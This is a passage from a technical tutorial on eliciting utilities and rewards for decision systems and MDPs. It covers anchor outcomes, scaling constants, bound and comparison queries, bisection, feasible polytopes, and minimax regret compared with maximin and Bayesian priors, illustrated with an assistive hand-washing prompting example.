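Widening the range of one attribute changes all the scaling constants. Suppose "long delay" means ten minutes and the first relative's constants are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The system then goes into a home where a delay can last an hour. The relative thinks the extra fifty minutes would lower the value by another 0.25 on the old scale. The worst outcome is now at −0.25, so the distance from worst to best is 1.25. Dividing by 1.25 returns the scale to the range 0 to 1.

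| | Worst delay is ten minutes | Worst delay is an hour |
|---|---|---|
| λ_T | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| λ_D | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| λ_P | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Local value of a ten-minute delay | 0 | 0.45 |
| Advantage of calling over waiting ten minutes | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The relative's tastes haven't changed, and calling is still better than waiting ten minutes. The advantage is smaller only because the unit of utility is larger. But if the analyst updates the local values for delay and keeps the old constants, waiting scores higher by 0.2 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.45), or about 0.04, and the program would wrongly recommend it.

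For the same reason, "How important is delay, from 0 to 10?" is a poor question unless it mentions the range of delays. *Anchor Levels as a New Tool for the Theory and Measurement of Multiattribute Utility* (Wakker, Jansen and Stiggelbout, 2004) describes weights as setting the exchange rates between attributes. An exchange rate needs a unit for each attribute, and here that unit is the attribute's range.

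Swing weighting, a standard method in decision analysis, asks people to compare the improvements from each feature's worst level to its best. Boutilier gives an additive example in which a car's colour runs from grey to red, its body from a wagon to a two-door, and its engine from 150 to 350 horsepower. The analyst asks the buyer to imagine the grey wagon with the weakest engine and choose one feature to raise to its best level. Suppose the buyer chooses the engine, which gets 100 points, then rates the other two improvements against it, giving 60 points to the body and 40 to the colour. Dividing by the total of 200 gives constants of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as in Boutilier's example.

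The improved cars in these questions are the same as the factor anchor outcomes for a worst-case reference. In swing weighting, the buyer answers with points, which express how strongly they feel about an improvement when nothing is at risk. Answers about gambles also reflect the buyer's attitude to risk. Someone may rate one improvement at twice another and still dislike the gamble that this ratio implies. Gambles are therefore the right measure for choices under uncertainty, though points are probably easier to give. Both methods depend on people attending to the range, which they often don't.

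Simply ranking the swings, without giving them points, rules out much of the space of possible constants. If the engine matters at least as much as the body, and the body at least as much as the colour, the engine's constant must be at least 1/3, the body's at most 1/2 and the colour's at most 1/3.

### Choosing outcomes a person can judge

A worst-case reference keeps the number of questions down, but it can make them strange, because few people have thought about the best way for a task to fail. The analyst could instead use an ordinary episode as the reference, such as one in which the person finished after some delay and a verbal prompt. With the original ranges, the first relative gives this episode a utility of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.75. Removing the delay raises the utility to 0.9, and making the delay long lowers it to 0.6, so λ_D, the difference between the two, is still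 0.3.

The familiar reference doubles the number of anchor utilities from three to six and makes each constant the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the relative places both of the delay's anchor utilities within 0.05 of their true values, λ_D can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. With the worst reference, one of the two utilities is exactly 0, so the same precision narrows the range to 0.25 to 0.35. A familiar reference may still do better in practice if people judge ordinary episodes more accurately.

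When factors overlap, the choice of reference also affects the constants. If the reference in the reduced example is "done, long delay, no intrusion", the best factor anchor outcome is the global best for both factors. The worst ones have utilities of 0.1 ("not done, long delay, no intrusion") and 0.4 ("done, long delay, caregiver called"), so the constants are 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 0.8 and 0.4. The local values change too, and the two sets of numbers describe the same eight utilities. The analyst can use either set but can't combine constants from one with local values from the other.

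Wakker and colleagues look for levels that avoid this dependence. They use "anchor levels" in a narrower sense, for a good level g and a bad level b of an attribute whose difference in utility is the same whatever the other attributes are. To test a pair, they compare two gambles that each give situation x or situation y with equal chance. The first gamble improves b to g in x, and the second does so in y. The pair passes if the person is indifferent between the gambles for every x and y. In the reduced example, intrusion fails this test because avoiding the caregiver is worth 0.2 with no delay and 0.1 with a long delay. The task also fails, with values of 0.6 and 0.4. In one of Wakker and colleagues' mathematical examples, an attribute can take any level from 0 to 1 and no pair of levels passes, but adding an artificial level of 2 creates a pair that does.

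Wakker and colleagues applied their method to quality of life during radiotherapy, where the value of one period depends on what comes before and after it. They report that anchor levels let them relate the questions exactly to the clients' own situation, which made the judgements simpler. This supports using familiar outcomes as anchors, although radiotherapy is very different from a system that prompts someone to wash their hands.

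Some anchor outcomes are impossible. If the caregiver lives twenty minutes away, "done, no delay, caregiver called" cannot happen, yet it is the best factor anchor outcome for {task, delay} when the reference is the worst case. A relative who answers a query about it may be imagining a neighbour instead. Changing the reference to "done, long delay, no intrusion" makes all the factor anchor outcomes possible, and the canonical form can then value the possible combinations without using the impossible one.

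Another solution is to choose different local anchors. Braziunas and Boutilier noted in 2005 that the two anchors don't have to be the best and worst settings, as long as their utilities differ. If "some delay" replaces "no delay" as the upper anchor in the additive example, λ_D falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and "no delay" gets a local value of 2, but the utilities stay the same. However, a local value can now lie outside the interval from 0 to 1, so the analyst can no longer use 0 and 1 as starting bounds.

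Anchors can also be so extreme that the outcomes between them are hard to compare. Suppose the analyst changes the worst outcome to include a severe scald, and the relative would accept at most a 1% chance of this new worst outcome, and a 99% chance of the best one, to avoid the old worst outcome. The old worst outcome then has a utility of 0.99. Outcomes that had utilities of 0.4 and 0.8 move to 0.994 and 0.998, so the relative has to tell apart gambles that differ by a few chances in a thousand.

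The new scale also changes what the regret tolerance means. A tolerance of 0.05 now exceeds the difference between the old best and worst outcomes, so the program could stop before asking anything about prompts or delays. If some action might cause a scald, the analyst can't leave the scald out. It is better to keep the everyday anchors at 0 and 1 and give the scald its own utility, here −99, so that the tolerance keeps its everyday meaning.

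### Anchoring the reward for one step

In an MDP, the scale applies to a single step, and an outcome describes one state and one action. In 2011, Regan and Boutilier studied factored MDPs, in which attributes describe each state, with additively independent rewards, so the additive version of the four stages applies directly. The best and worst steps get rewards of 1 and 0. Steps with one attribute at its best and the others at their worst provide the constants. In *POMDP Models for Assistive Technology*, Hoey, Poupart and colleagues model assistance for elderly people with a partially observable MDP, in which the system cannot observe the state directly. The relative can still judge a state from its description, even if the system cannot detect it.

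The question has to separate the step from its consequences, as in "Think only about the next minute. Whatever happens in it, everything afterwards will be exactly the same. Would you rather have a minute of delay with a verbal prompt, or a gamble between the best minute and the worst one?" Let r be the reward for the sure option, p the probability that the gamble gives the best minute, γ the discount factor, and V the value of everything afterwards. The best minute has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, so the sure option is worth r + γV and the gamble is worth p + γV. If the respondent is indifferent between them, the γV terms cancel and r = p.

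If the person imagines the usual consequences instead, the answer can be far off. In the machine example, suppose a gentle step earns 0.4, so the best policy is always to run hard, which is worth 2.5. The owner judges the current step by its long-term value and assumes that a new machine will run hard from the next step on. A gentle step therefore seems to be worth 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.4, a hard step 2.5, and a step on a worn machine 0. The owner is indifferent at p = 2.4/2.5 = 0.96, so the program records a reward of 0.96 for a gentle step. It then calculates the value of always running gently as 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 and recommends that policy. The policy's true value is 2, so the owner loses 0.5 compared with running hard, but the program reports no possible loss.

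Knox and Stone (2014) offer some indirect evidence that people can provide usable rewards for single steps. Their algorithm, which takes future rewards into account, learned successfully from human trainers' rewards in several user studies. But rewarding a program as it learns is a different task from answering questions about imagined minutes. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, by Weng and Zanuttini, starts from rewards that the analyst can only rank and has a tutor compare sequences of them. The sequences include later steps, so the tutor doesn't have to ignore those steps when answering.

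### When the zero point matters

The anchors 0 and 1 are harmless in an infinite-horizon discounted MDP. If the analyst replaces every reward r with ar + b, where a is positive, a policy with value V gets the value

aV + b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = aV + b/(1 − γ).

Every policy's value gains the same constant, so the ranking stays the same and regret changes only by the factor a. But how strict a tolerance is depends on γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, policy values can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ is 0.8 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A tolerance of 0.05 is then 1% of the scale in the first case and 0.05% in the second. Multiplying all policy values by 1 − γ puts them between 0 and 1 and makes tolerances comparable.

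The constant no longer cancels if the process stops at different times under different policies. Suppose an episode ends when the person finishes the task. Waiting takes six steps with a reward of −1 each, and calling the caregiver takes two steps with a reward of −2 each. There is no discounting, and a finished task earns 0 from then on. The best reward for a step is therefore 0 and the worst is −2. To put rewards between 0 and 1, the analyst adds 2 and divides by 2.

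| | Wait | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the task is finished | 6 | 2 |
| Original total | −6 | −4 |
| Rescaled reward per step | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rescaled total, stopping at the end of the task | 3 | 0 |
| Rescaled total over six steps, including time after the task | 3 | 4 |

Calling is better on the original scale, but waiting has the higher rescaled total if the sum stops when the task ends. Each extra step of delay now adds 0.5, so the program gains by dragging the task out. The last row corrects this by also counting the steps after the task ends. Each of these has a rescaled reward of 1, and calling leaves four of them within the six steps. Calling is then better by 1, which is half its original advantage of 2 because rescaling divides rewards by 2.

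Discounting doesn't prevent the reversal. With a discount factor of 0.8, the original totals are −3.69 for waiting and −3.60 for calling. If the sum stops when the task is done, the rescaled totals are 1.84 for waiting and 0 for calling. The analyst therefore has to treat the time after the task as a state with its own reward, on the same scale as the others. The relative then has one more outcome to judge, a minute in which the task is over and nothing needs doing.

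## What a bound query asks and what each answer rules out

With the anchors in place, every unknown is a point on a scale, and a bound query is a question about whether that point lies above or below some number. In 2007, Braziunas and Boutilier described four types of yes-or-no question. Local bound queries and local comparison queries are about the settings of one factor, while anchor bound queries and anchor comparison queries are about full outcomes. The relative from the prompting example can answer all four. This example uses the full version with additive independence and the worst outcome as the reference, so the unknowns are v_D, v_P, λ_D and λ_P.

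### Questions about one factor

A local bound query compares one setting of a factor with a gamble on that factor's local anchors. To learn about v_P, the analyst could ask the relative, "Suppose the delay and whether the task gets done are the same either way. Would you rather have a verbal prompt for certain, or a gamble with an 80% chance of no intrusion and a 20% chance of a call to the caregiver?" The answer implies that v_P ≥ 0.8 if the relative prefers the prompt and v_P < 0.8 if the relative prefers the gamble. Preferring the gamble therefore rules out every utility function in which a prompt is almost as good as no intrusion. Six of the 18 outcomes include a verbal prompt, so one answer limits the utilities of all six.

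The relative must consider one probability and three levels of one attribute, and assume that nothing else differs. With overlapping factors, the relative must also remember the reference levels of the interacting attributes. In the reduced example, a question about the factor {delay, intrusion} assumes that the task doesn't get done. Under that assumption, "long delay, no intrusion" has a local value of 0.25. If the relative forgets the assumption and imagines that the task does get done, the same combination lies (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) of the way up the scale, or about 0.17. The relative would then answer no to a query at p = 0.2, when the correct answer is yes.

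A local comparison query asks which of two settings of the same factor is better, without a gamble. In the additive example it would be pointless, because delay and intrusion each have only one level between the best and the worst. But if the analyst had combined them into a single factor with nine settings, the question could be, "Whether the task gets done doesn't depend on your choice. Would you rather have some delay with a verbal prompt, or a long delay with no intrusion?" Choosing the first means v(some, prompt) ≥ v(long, none), and choosing the second means v(some, prompt) < v(long, none). Options V (prompt) and W (wait) have these settings, so the answer also settles which of the two is better, without giving either a numerical value.

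The analyst can add some inequalities without asking a question. If the relative prefers less delay and less intrusion, then some delay with a prompt is better than a long delay with a call to the caregiver. Similarly, if the relative has already said that A is better than B and B is better than C, the program can infer that A is better than C. Braziunas and Boutilier's program skips comparisons when the current bounds or a chain of earlier answers already determine the result.

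### Questions about full outcomes

Local questions can't determine the scaling constants. An anchor bound query puts a bound on one by comparing a factor anchor outcome with a gamble on the global anchors. For intrusion, the analyst could ask the relative, "Would you rather have a long delay in which nobody steps in and the task doesn't get done, or a gamble with a 20% chance of the best result (the task done with no delay or intrusion) and an 80% chance of the worst (a long delay, a call to the caregiver and the task still not done)?" If the relative prefers the sure outcome, its utility is at least 0.2. The worst factor anchor outcome has a utility of 0, so λ_P ≥ 0.2. If the relative prefers the gamble, λ_P < 0.2. Suppose this relative prefers the sure outcome.

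This is the most demanding of the four types because the relative has to picture three complete outcomes and weigh a probability. Here each outcome has only three attributes, but the car-rental problem that Braziunas and Boutilier used for testing has 26.

An anchor comparison query removes the gamble. For example, we might ask the relative, "Suppose the task won't get done either way. Would you rather have no delay but a call to the caregiver, or a long delay with no intrusion?" If the relative prefers the first, λ_D ≥ λ_P, and otherwise λ_D < λ_P. Since u(W) − u(C) = λ_P − λ_D, the answer would also show whether waiting is better than calling. Braziunas and Boutilier expect these questions to be much easier than anchor bound queries, but they had not yet tried either on people.

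The sample question in their paper compares the best factor anchor outcome of one factor with the worst of another. An analyst can predict that the first is always at least as good, because the reference outcome can't be better than the first or worse than the second. The useful comparisons are between two best anchor outcomes, as in the example, or between two worst ones.

Both types of bound query turn a choice about a gamble into a number by assuming that the person maximizes expected utility. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* shows that standard elicitation can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, a rival model in which people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. If the relative treats an 80% chance as if it were 70%, choosing the gamble means that v_P is below 0.7, not just below 0.8. Comparisons between sure outcomes don't have this problem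 because they contain no probabilities.

### Questions about rewards in an MDP

For MDPs, Regan and Boutilier use the question "Is r(s, a) ≥ b?", where b lies between the current bounds on the reward. It seems to call for a judgement about numbers, but they point out that an analyst can recast it as a standard gamble between the best and worst steps. With rewards from 0 to 1, the gamble gives the best step with probability b. On a scale from r_min to r_max, the probability is

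p = (b − r_min)/(r_max − r_min).

If rewards run from −2 to 0, for example, asking whether a reward is at least −0.5 means offering a 75% chance of the best step. As before, the person has to judge the step apart from its consequences.

The analyst can ask about any state and action, including ones the system has never encountered. In online reinforcement learning, a program receives information about the reward only in its current state, so it has to balance learning about new states against earning reward in familiar ones. Regan and Boutilier's method avoids this trade-off because asking about a state doesn't require visiting it.

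In the 2009 experiments, each answer moved one bound on one reward, which is slow when there are 900 rewards. With the additive rewards that Regan and Boutilier studied in 2011, an answer about one level of an attribute affects every state with that level.

Comparing whole policies would also fit this framework. If a person prefers a policy with visitation frequencies f to one with frequencies g, then r·f ≥ r·g, which is a linear inequality in the rewards. In the machine example, preferring "always gentle" to "always hard" means the reward for a gentle step is at least 0.5. Regan and Boutilier suggest describing trajectories by how often important events occur. The relative might compare an afternoon with three long delays and no calls to one with one long delay and two calls. Without discounting, those counts would be the coefficients in the inequality.

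### Halving the gap

If the analyst asks about the midpoint of an interval, either answer halves it. After k such answers, the interval is 2⁻ᵏ times its original width. For someone whose v_P is 0.6, the first seven questions go as follows.

| Question | p | Is v_P at least p? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | no | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | no | 0.5 to 0.625 |
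| 4 | 0.5625 | yes | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | yes | 0.5938 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | no | 0.5938 to 0.6094 |
| 7 | 0.6016 | no | 0.5938 to 0.6016 |

Six answers leave a gap of about 0.016, and the seventh brings it down to 0.008, which is below 0.01. Any other choice of p is a bet on the answer. Asking about 0.9 first would leave a gap of only 0.1 after a yes, but 0.9 after a no. (The midpoint isn't always the best choice for the decision, which may depend on one particular value, such as 0.5 in the machine example.)

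Asking the person to name the indifference probability is quicker. An answer accurate to within 0.01 narrows the range as much as about six or seven yes-or-no questions. In 2005, Braziunas and Boutilier first explained their procedure with this direct question, then replaced it with a yes-or-no version they considered more realistic. The advantage of the yes-or-no version is clearest when the person's preferences are vague. A relative who feels that v_P is between 0.55 and 0.7 can comfortably answer the first two questions in the table, but would have to invent a number if asked for one.

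An answer to a bound query also rules out fewer values than an exact number does. If the relative says 0.6, the program records v_P = 0.6 and discards every other value, including 0.58. A yes to a bound query discards only the values below p. But the advantage shrinks as the gap narrows. The third question in the table, at 0.625, already falls within this relative's vague range, and by the seventh the relative has to tell 0.59 from 0.60.

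Seven questions for each of the four unknowns would total 28. The car-rental model has 378 utility parameters, so the same precision would take up to 2,646 questions. Bisection is practical only because most of the gaps can stay wide.

### When the person isn't sure

As p approaches the person's indifference point, neither option is clearly better and the person may say "I'm not sure". Regan and Boutilier suggest treating this as approximate indifference, which means that the value lies within some small distance ε of the query point. If the relative is unsure at p = 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the program records

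0.45 ≤ v_P ≤ 0.55,

and keeps any existing bound that is tighter. For a comparison, the corresponding record would be that the two values differ by at most ε.

This makes "I'm not sure" a very informative answer, because it reduces the gap from 1 to 0.1, whereas a yes or no would have left 0.5. That is reasonable if the relative has thought about both options and finds them about equally good. But people also say they aren't sure when the question is confusing or when they have never thought about the matter. Then the band may exclude the true value. The analyst can choose a larger ε or, if the relative has no view, record nothing and ask something else.

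### The shape of the feasible set

Every answer to one of these questions is a linear inequality, and the feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities. If the answers are all bounds, the set is a box with one dimension for each unknown. It is a rectangle for two unknowns, an ordinary box for three, and a hyperrectangle for more. Tightening a bound removes a slice from one side of the box.

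A comparison query divides the feasible set along a line at an angle to the axes. In the version that combines delay and intrusion into one factor, let x be the local value of "some delay, verbal prompt" and y the local value of "long delay, no intrusion". Suppose earlier answers have placed x between 0.3 and 0.8 and y between 0.4 and 0.9. On a graph with x across and y up, the feasible set is a square with sides of 0.5. The comparison query asks whether x is at least y, and the line x = y crosses the square from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.8).

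A yes answer rules out the part of the square above the line and leaves a triangle with corners at (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.8), which covers 32% of the square. The answer also tightens two bounds, because x must now be at least 0.4 and y at most 0.8.

A no answer removes the triangle and leaves 68% of the square. This time none of the four bounds moves, because x can still be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.8, and y as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.9. A program that stored only the bounds would lose the answer. Braziunas and Boutilier use the smallest box around the feasible set to estimate how helpful a question might be, because this is fast, but they keep the diagonal cuts when they calculate regret.

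With many unknowns, such cuts leave a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Regan and Boutilier write it as Cr ≤ d, where r is the list of rewards, and each row of C and the matching entry of d give one inequality. A bound on a single reward has one nonzero entry in its row of C, and a comparison between two rewards has two. (A "no" answer gives a strict inequality, but including the boundary makes no practical difference.) Inequalities can also come from an expert's prior knowledge or from observations of what the person does. Weng and Zanuttini also use a polytope to represent the reward functions that fit a given set of preferences.

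A polytope is convex, so the average of any two feasible functions is also feasible. This makes it possible to search the set for the largest loss with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints.

### Local values times scaling constants

The utility of prompting, λ_T + λ_D·v_D + λ_P·v_P, isn't linear in the unknowns because it multiplies some of them together. Suppose one feasible function has λ_P = 0.2 and v_P = 0.8, with a product of 0.16, and another has λ_P = 0.4 and v_P = 0.3, with a product of 0.12. Averaging the unknowns gives λ_P = 0.3 and v_P = 0.55, whose product is 0.165, higher than either original product.

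A change of variables solves this. Let w_P = λ_P·v_P and w_D = λ_D·v_D. The utility of prompting becomes λ_T + w_D + w_P, which is linear. With the worst outcome as the reference, w_P is the utility of "not done, long delay, verbal prompt". The relative still answers questions about v_P, and the program multiplies both sides of each resulting inequality by λ_P.

| What the person says | With v | With w |
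|---|---|---|
| Local bound: a prompt is at least as good as the gamble | v_P ≥ p | w_P ≥ pλ_P |
| Local comparison: one setting is at least as good as another | v ≥ v′ | w ≥ w′ |
| Anchor bound: the anchor outcome is at least as good as the gamble | λ_P ≥ p | λ_P ≥ p |
| Anchor comparison: avoiding delay matters at least as much as avoiding intrusion | λ_D ≥ λ_P | λ_D ≥ λ_P |
| Comparison of options: prompting is at least as good as waiting | λ_D·v_D + λ_P·v_P ≥ λ_P | w_D + w_P ≥ λ_P |

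The first row stays linear because p is a fixed number from the question. The second row works because both settings belong to the same factor and so share a scaling constant. Multiplying by that constant doesn't reverse the inequality, since scaling constants are never negative when the local anchors are the best and worst settings. If λ_P is 0, then w_P is 0 and the value of v_P makes no difference.

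The substitution fails when local values from different factors are compared directly. The statement v_D ≥ v_P becomes w_D·λ_P ≥ w_P·λ_D, which again multiplies unknowns. None of the four query types produces such a statement, so it could arise only if the analyst assumed it, for instance by assuming that the relative finds some delay no worse on the delay scale than a prompt is on the intrusion scale.

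Suppose λ_P is between 0.2 and 0.4 and v_P is between 0.3 and 0.8. Plotting v_P against λ_P, these bounds form a rectangle. Plotting w_P = λ_P v_P against λ_P, they form a trapezoid between the lines w_P = 0.3λ_P and w_P = 0.8λ_P, where w_P ranges from 0.06 to 0.16 at λ_P = 0.2 and from 0.12 to 0.32 at λ_P = 0.4. The program has to include both sloping lines as constraints. If it only required w_P to be between 0.06 and 0.32, it would allow w_P = 0.32 with λ_P = 0.2, which makes v_P 1.6, twice its upper bound.

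Braziunas and Boutilier handle the products differently. They keep λ and v separate and work out the worst case for the local values first. For example, prompting is better than waiting by

λ_D·v_D − λ_P(1 − v_P).

If v_D is at most 0.9 and v_P at most 0.8, this advantage is largest when both are at their upper bounds, whatever the scaling constants are. It is then 0.9λ_D − 0.2λ_P, which is linear in the constants. Maximizing over the local values only requires choosing the right end of each interval, unless there are also local comparisons, in which case it takes a small linear program for each factor. In a workshop version of the paper, Braziunas and Boutilier add a shortcut for cases where the anchor utilities of different factors have independent bounds. Each scaling constant can then be set separately to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

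Both approaches give the same result as long as each constraint on local values involves only one factor. The original approach leaves less to calculate once the local part is done. In the car-rental model, which has 13 factors, only 26 anchor utilities are still unknown at that point. The substitution keeps a separate w for every local value, but it can handle more kinds of answer. For example, if the relative says prompting is better than waiting, as in the last row of the table, the answer links two factors. Braziunas and Boutilier note that such links generally make their regret calculation quadratic, whereas with w it stays linear.

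Neither approach removes every product. When the program also has to search for the best alternative among billions of cars, it multiplies each scaling constant by a variable that is 1 if the car has a certain setting and 0 if not. Braziunas and Boutilier replace that product with a new variable, which they constrain to equal the constant if the car has the setting and 0 if not.

### Where the answers leave the example

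After a few more bound queries, the relative's answers have narrowed all four unknowns.

| Unknown | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_P, local value of a verbal prompt | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| v_D, local value of some delay | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| λ_P, scaling constant for intrusion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| λ_D, scaling constant for delay | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The upper bound on v_P comes from the local bound query in which the relative chose the gamble with an 80% chance of no intrusion. The lower bound on λ_P comes from the anchor bound query in which the relative turned down a 20% chance of the best result. The other six bounds come from similar questions. The analyst asked about round numbers rather than midpoints, so the gaps are uneven. Eight midpoint questions, two for each unknown, would have made every gap 0.25.

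The scaling constants must sum to 1, so λ_T is between 0.2 and 0.7. This adds no further restriction on the other two constants, because λ_D + λ_P can't exceed 0.8 anyway. The relative hasn't answered any comparison queries yet, so the feasible set in terms of λ and v is a four-dimensional box.

The two relatives from the discussion of scaling constants disagree about whether calling the caregiver is better than waiting, but both fit within these bounds, so the answers so far don't distinguish between them.

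## How regret measures the uncertainty that remains

Any of the three options could be best within the bounds the relative has given so far. Waiting is best if intrusion matters much more than delay, calling is best if delay matters much more and a prompt is nearly as bad as a call, and prompting is best if a prompt hardly bothers anyone. A recommendation made now could be wrong, so the program needs to calculate how much the relative might lose by following it.

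### Regret for a pair of options, and for all of them

The pairwise regret of choosing option x over option x′ is the largest advantage that x′ could have under any utility function u in the feasible set U:

R(x, x′) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)].

The max regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available option, MR(x) = max over x′ of R(x, x′). Minimax regret is the smallest max regret of any option, and the program recommends the option that achieves it.

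Suppose the program is considering W (wait) and compares it with V (prompt). With v_D and v_P at their upper bounds, V's advantage over W is 0.9λ_D − 0.2λ_P. This is largest when λ_D is at its upper bound and λ_P is at its lower bound, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32. The calculation is the same for the other pairs.

| Recommended option | Regret against W | Regret against V | Regret against C | Max regret |
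|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: wait | | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| V: prompt | 0.25 | | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| C: call | 0.30 | 0.31 | | 0.31 |

The program recommends prompting, with a minimax regret of 0.25. Each max regret has a witness, which consists of the better alternative and a utility function that makes it better by that amount.

| Worst case for | λ_D | λ_P | v_D | v_P | u(W) | u(V) | u(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
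| W | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| V | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The guarantee follows from the definitions. Suppose the recommended option x has a max regret of δ. For any feasible function u and any alternative x′, the loss u(x′) − u(x) can't exceed R(x, x′), because R(x, x′) is the largest such difference in the feasible set. R(x, x′) can't exceed δ, because δ is the largest pairwise regret for x. So no alternative is better than x by more than δ under any feasible function, and the feasible functions include the relative's true one if the structure and the answers are right.

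Here δ is a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes, so a program with a tolerance of 0.05 would continue querying. Another answer can't raise any option's max regret, because the maximum is taken over the feasible reward functions and an answer can only remove some of them. If minimax regret reaches zero, the recommended option is optimal under every feasible function.

### The worst utility compared with the worst loss

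Maximin, a more familiar cautious rule, picks the option whose lowest possible utility is highest. The utility of waiting or calling can fall to 0.60, while that of prompting can fall to 0.44, so maximin does not pick prompting, but minimax regret does.

Prompting has a utility of 0.44 when both scaling constants are 0.4 and both local values are 0.3. Under that function, waiting and calling are each worth 0.60, so prompting loses 0.16. But under other feasible functions, waiting can lose 0.32 and calling 0.31. Maximin does not account for these losses because it never compares two options under the same function. Regan and Boutilier write that regret penalizes a policy on a given reward "only if there exists" another policy that does better there.

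The two rules also lead to different choices for the machine when the reward g for a gentle step is known only to be between 0.45 and 0.6. Maximin selects hard running because its value of 2.5 is certain, while minimax regret selects gentle running because its maximum regret is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for hard running.

Maximin is the right rule for someone who needs a guaranteed floor. If anything below 0.5 would be unacceptable to the relative, prompting is too risky at this point. The floor is often a poor guide for someone who wants to do well, and some recent evidence from language models supports this. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) studies models trained on the scores of a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings. The scores are estimates, so training accounts for every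 set of rewards within some distance of them.

Suppose two replies to a prompt have scores of 1 and 0.8, and the true rewards can differ from the scores by a total of up to 0.5. Maximin gives each reply half the time, even though one scored higher. Minimax regret gives the higher-scoring reply 70% of the time, which limits the expected loss to 0.21. Always giving that reply could lose 0.3, if the other one is really worth 1.3.

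In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the highest average reward was 1.43 for the regret method and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms that ignore the uncertainty. So in this test, guarding against the worst value did worse than ignoring the uncertainty. However, the experiment used only one benchmark, and a separate reward model scored the results rather than a person.

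### Averaging over a prior

A Bayesian program starts with a prior (a probability distribution over utility functions), updates it after each answer, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. If the four unknowns in the prompting example are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in their intervals, expected utility is 0.765 for prompting, 0.75 for waiting and 0.70 for calling. The Bayesian program therefore also recommends prompting, but by a margin of only 0.015. The average of λ_P is 0.3 under this prior, and if it were above 1/3, the program would recommend waiting.

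An analyst therefore needs good reasons for the prior, even one that spreads the probability evenly, because the result depends on which quantities the program treats as unknowns. The program could equally well use the products w_D = λ_D·v_D and w_P = λ_P·v_P instead of v_D and v_P. Spreading the probability evenly over the feasible set of those products raises prompting's lead over waiting from 0.015 to 0.028, although the relative has given no new information.

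Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, found a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning for MDPs, in which a program infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. A popular prior gives equal weight to every reward function in a box, but some policies are optimal in a larger part of the box than others, so this prior implicitly gives those policies more weight. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that give the policies equal weight.

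With a suitable prior, the calculation can be easy. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, its average value over the prior equals its value under the average reward, and an ordinary MDP solver can find the best policy for that average reward. The hard parts are choosing the prior and updating it as answers come in. The result is only an average, so an expected loss of 0.01 could mean a small loss in every case or a large one in a few.

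### Two objections to minimax regret

Adding an option that the program would never recommend can change which of the other options it recommends. Suppose the system can also give up on the task at once, which leaves the task undone but causes no delay or intrusion. This outcome has a utility of λ_D + λ_P. If both constants are 0.4, its utility is 0.8, because finishing the task matters little at those values.

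| Option | Max regret without giving up | Max regret with giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Prompt | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Call | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Give up | | 0.65 |

Adding the option of giving up changes the recommendation from prompting to calling, even though giving up has by far the largest max regret. This looks irrational, like switching from fish to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves snails. Maximin and expected utility don't have this defect because they score each option on its own.

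The change does reflect a real risk, though, because some feasible relatives would rather give up than prompt. For one of them, prompting would lose 0.36 compared with an option that is now available, so it would be false to guarantee a loss of at most 0.25. The effect also depends on not knowing which the relative prefers. If the relative says that prompting is better than giving up, the original options' max regrets all return to their earlier values and the program recommends prompting again. And once an option has a max regret of zero, adding an alternative that is never better can't displace it. The objection therefore matters most when the analyst has to stop early, and the analyst should then check that the list contains only options the system could actually use.

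The other objection is that minimax regret gives full weight to reward functions that are very unlikely. The worst case for prompting requires λ_P to be at the top of its interval and the other three unknowns to be at the bottom of theirs. Under the even prior above, the chance that all four fall within the tenth of their intervals nearest to those ends is 1 in 10,000. With hundreds of unknowns, the chance of being that close to the worst case is far smaller. Lazzati and Metelli call worst-case methods potentially too conservative. They add that the result depends on the bounds, and that regret would be infinite in their setting without any.

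The anchors partly address the point about bounds, because 0 and 1 stand for outcomes the respondent has chosen rather than arbitrary limits. Each answer also rules out some of the unlikely corners, and an analyst without trustworthy probabilities can't say which ones to ignore. An analyst who has such probabilities can combine the two approaches, as Braziunas and Boutilier planned to do by using probabilities to choose questions and regret to make the final decision. But an analyst who has good data on many similar people and cares about the average result has little reason to prefer minimax regret.

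### Calculating regret for one-off choices

For three options and four unknowns, the calculation fits on a sheet of paper. But the car-rental problem Braziunas and Boutilier used has about 61 billion combinations of attribute levels, so the program can't compare every pair of cars.

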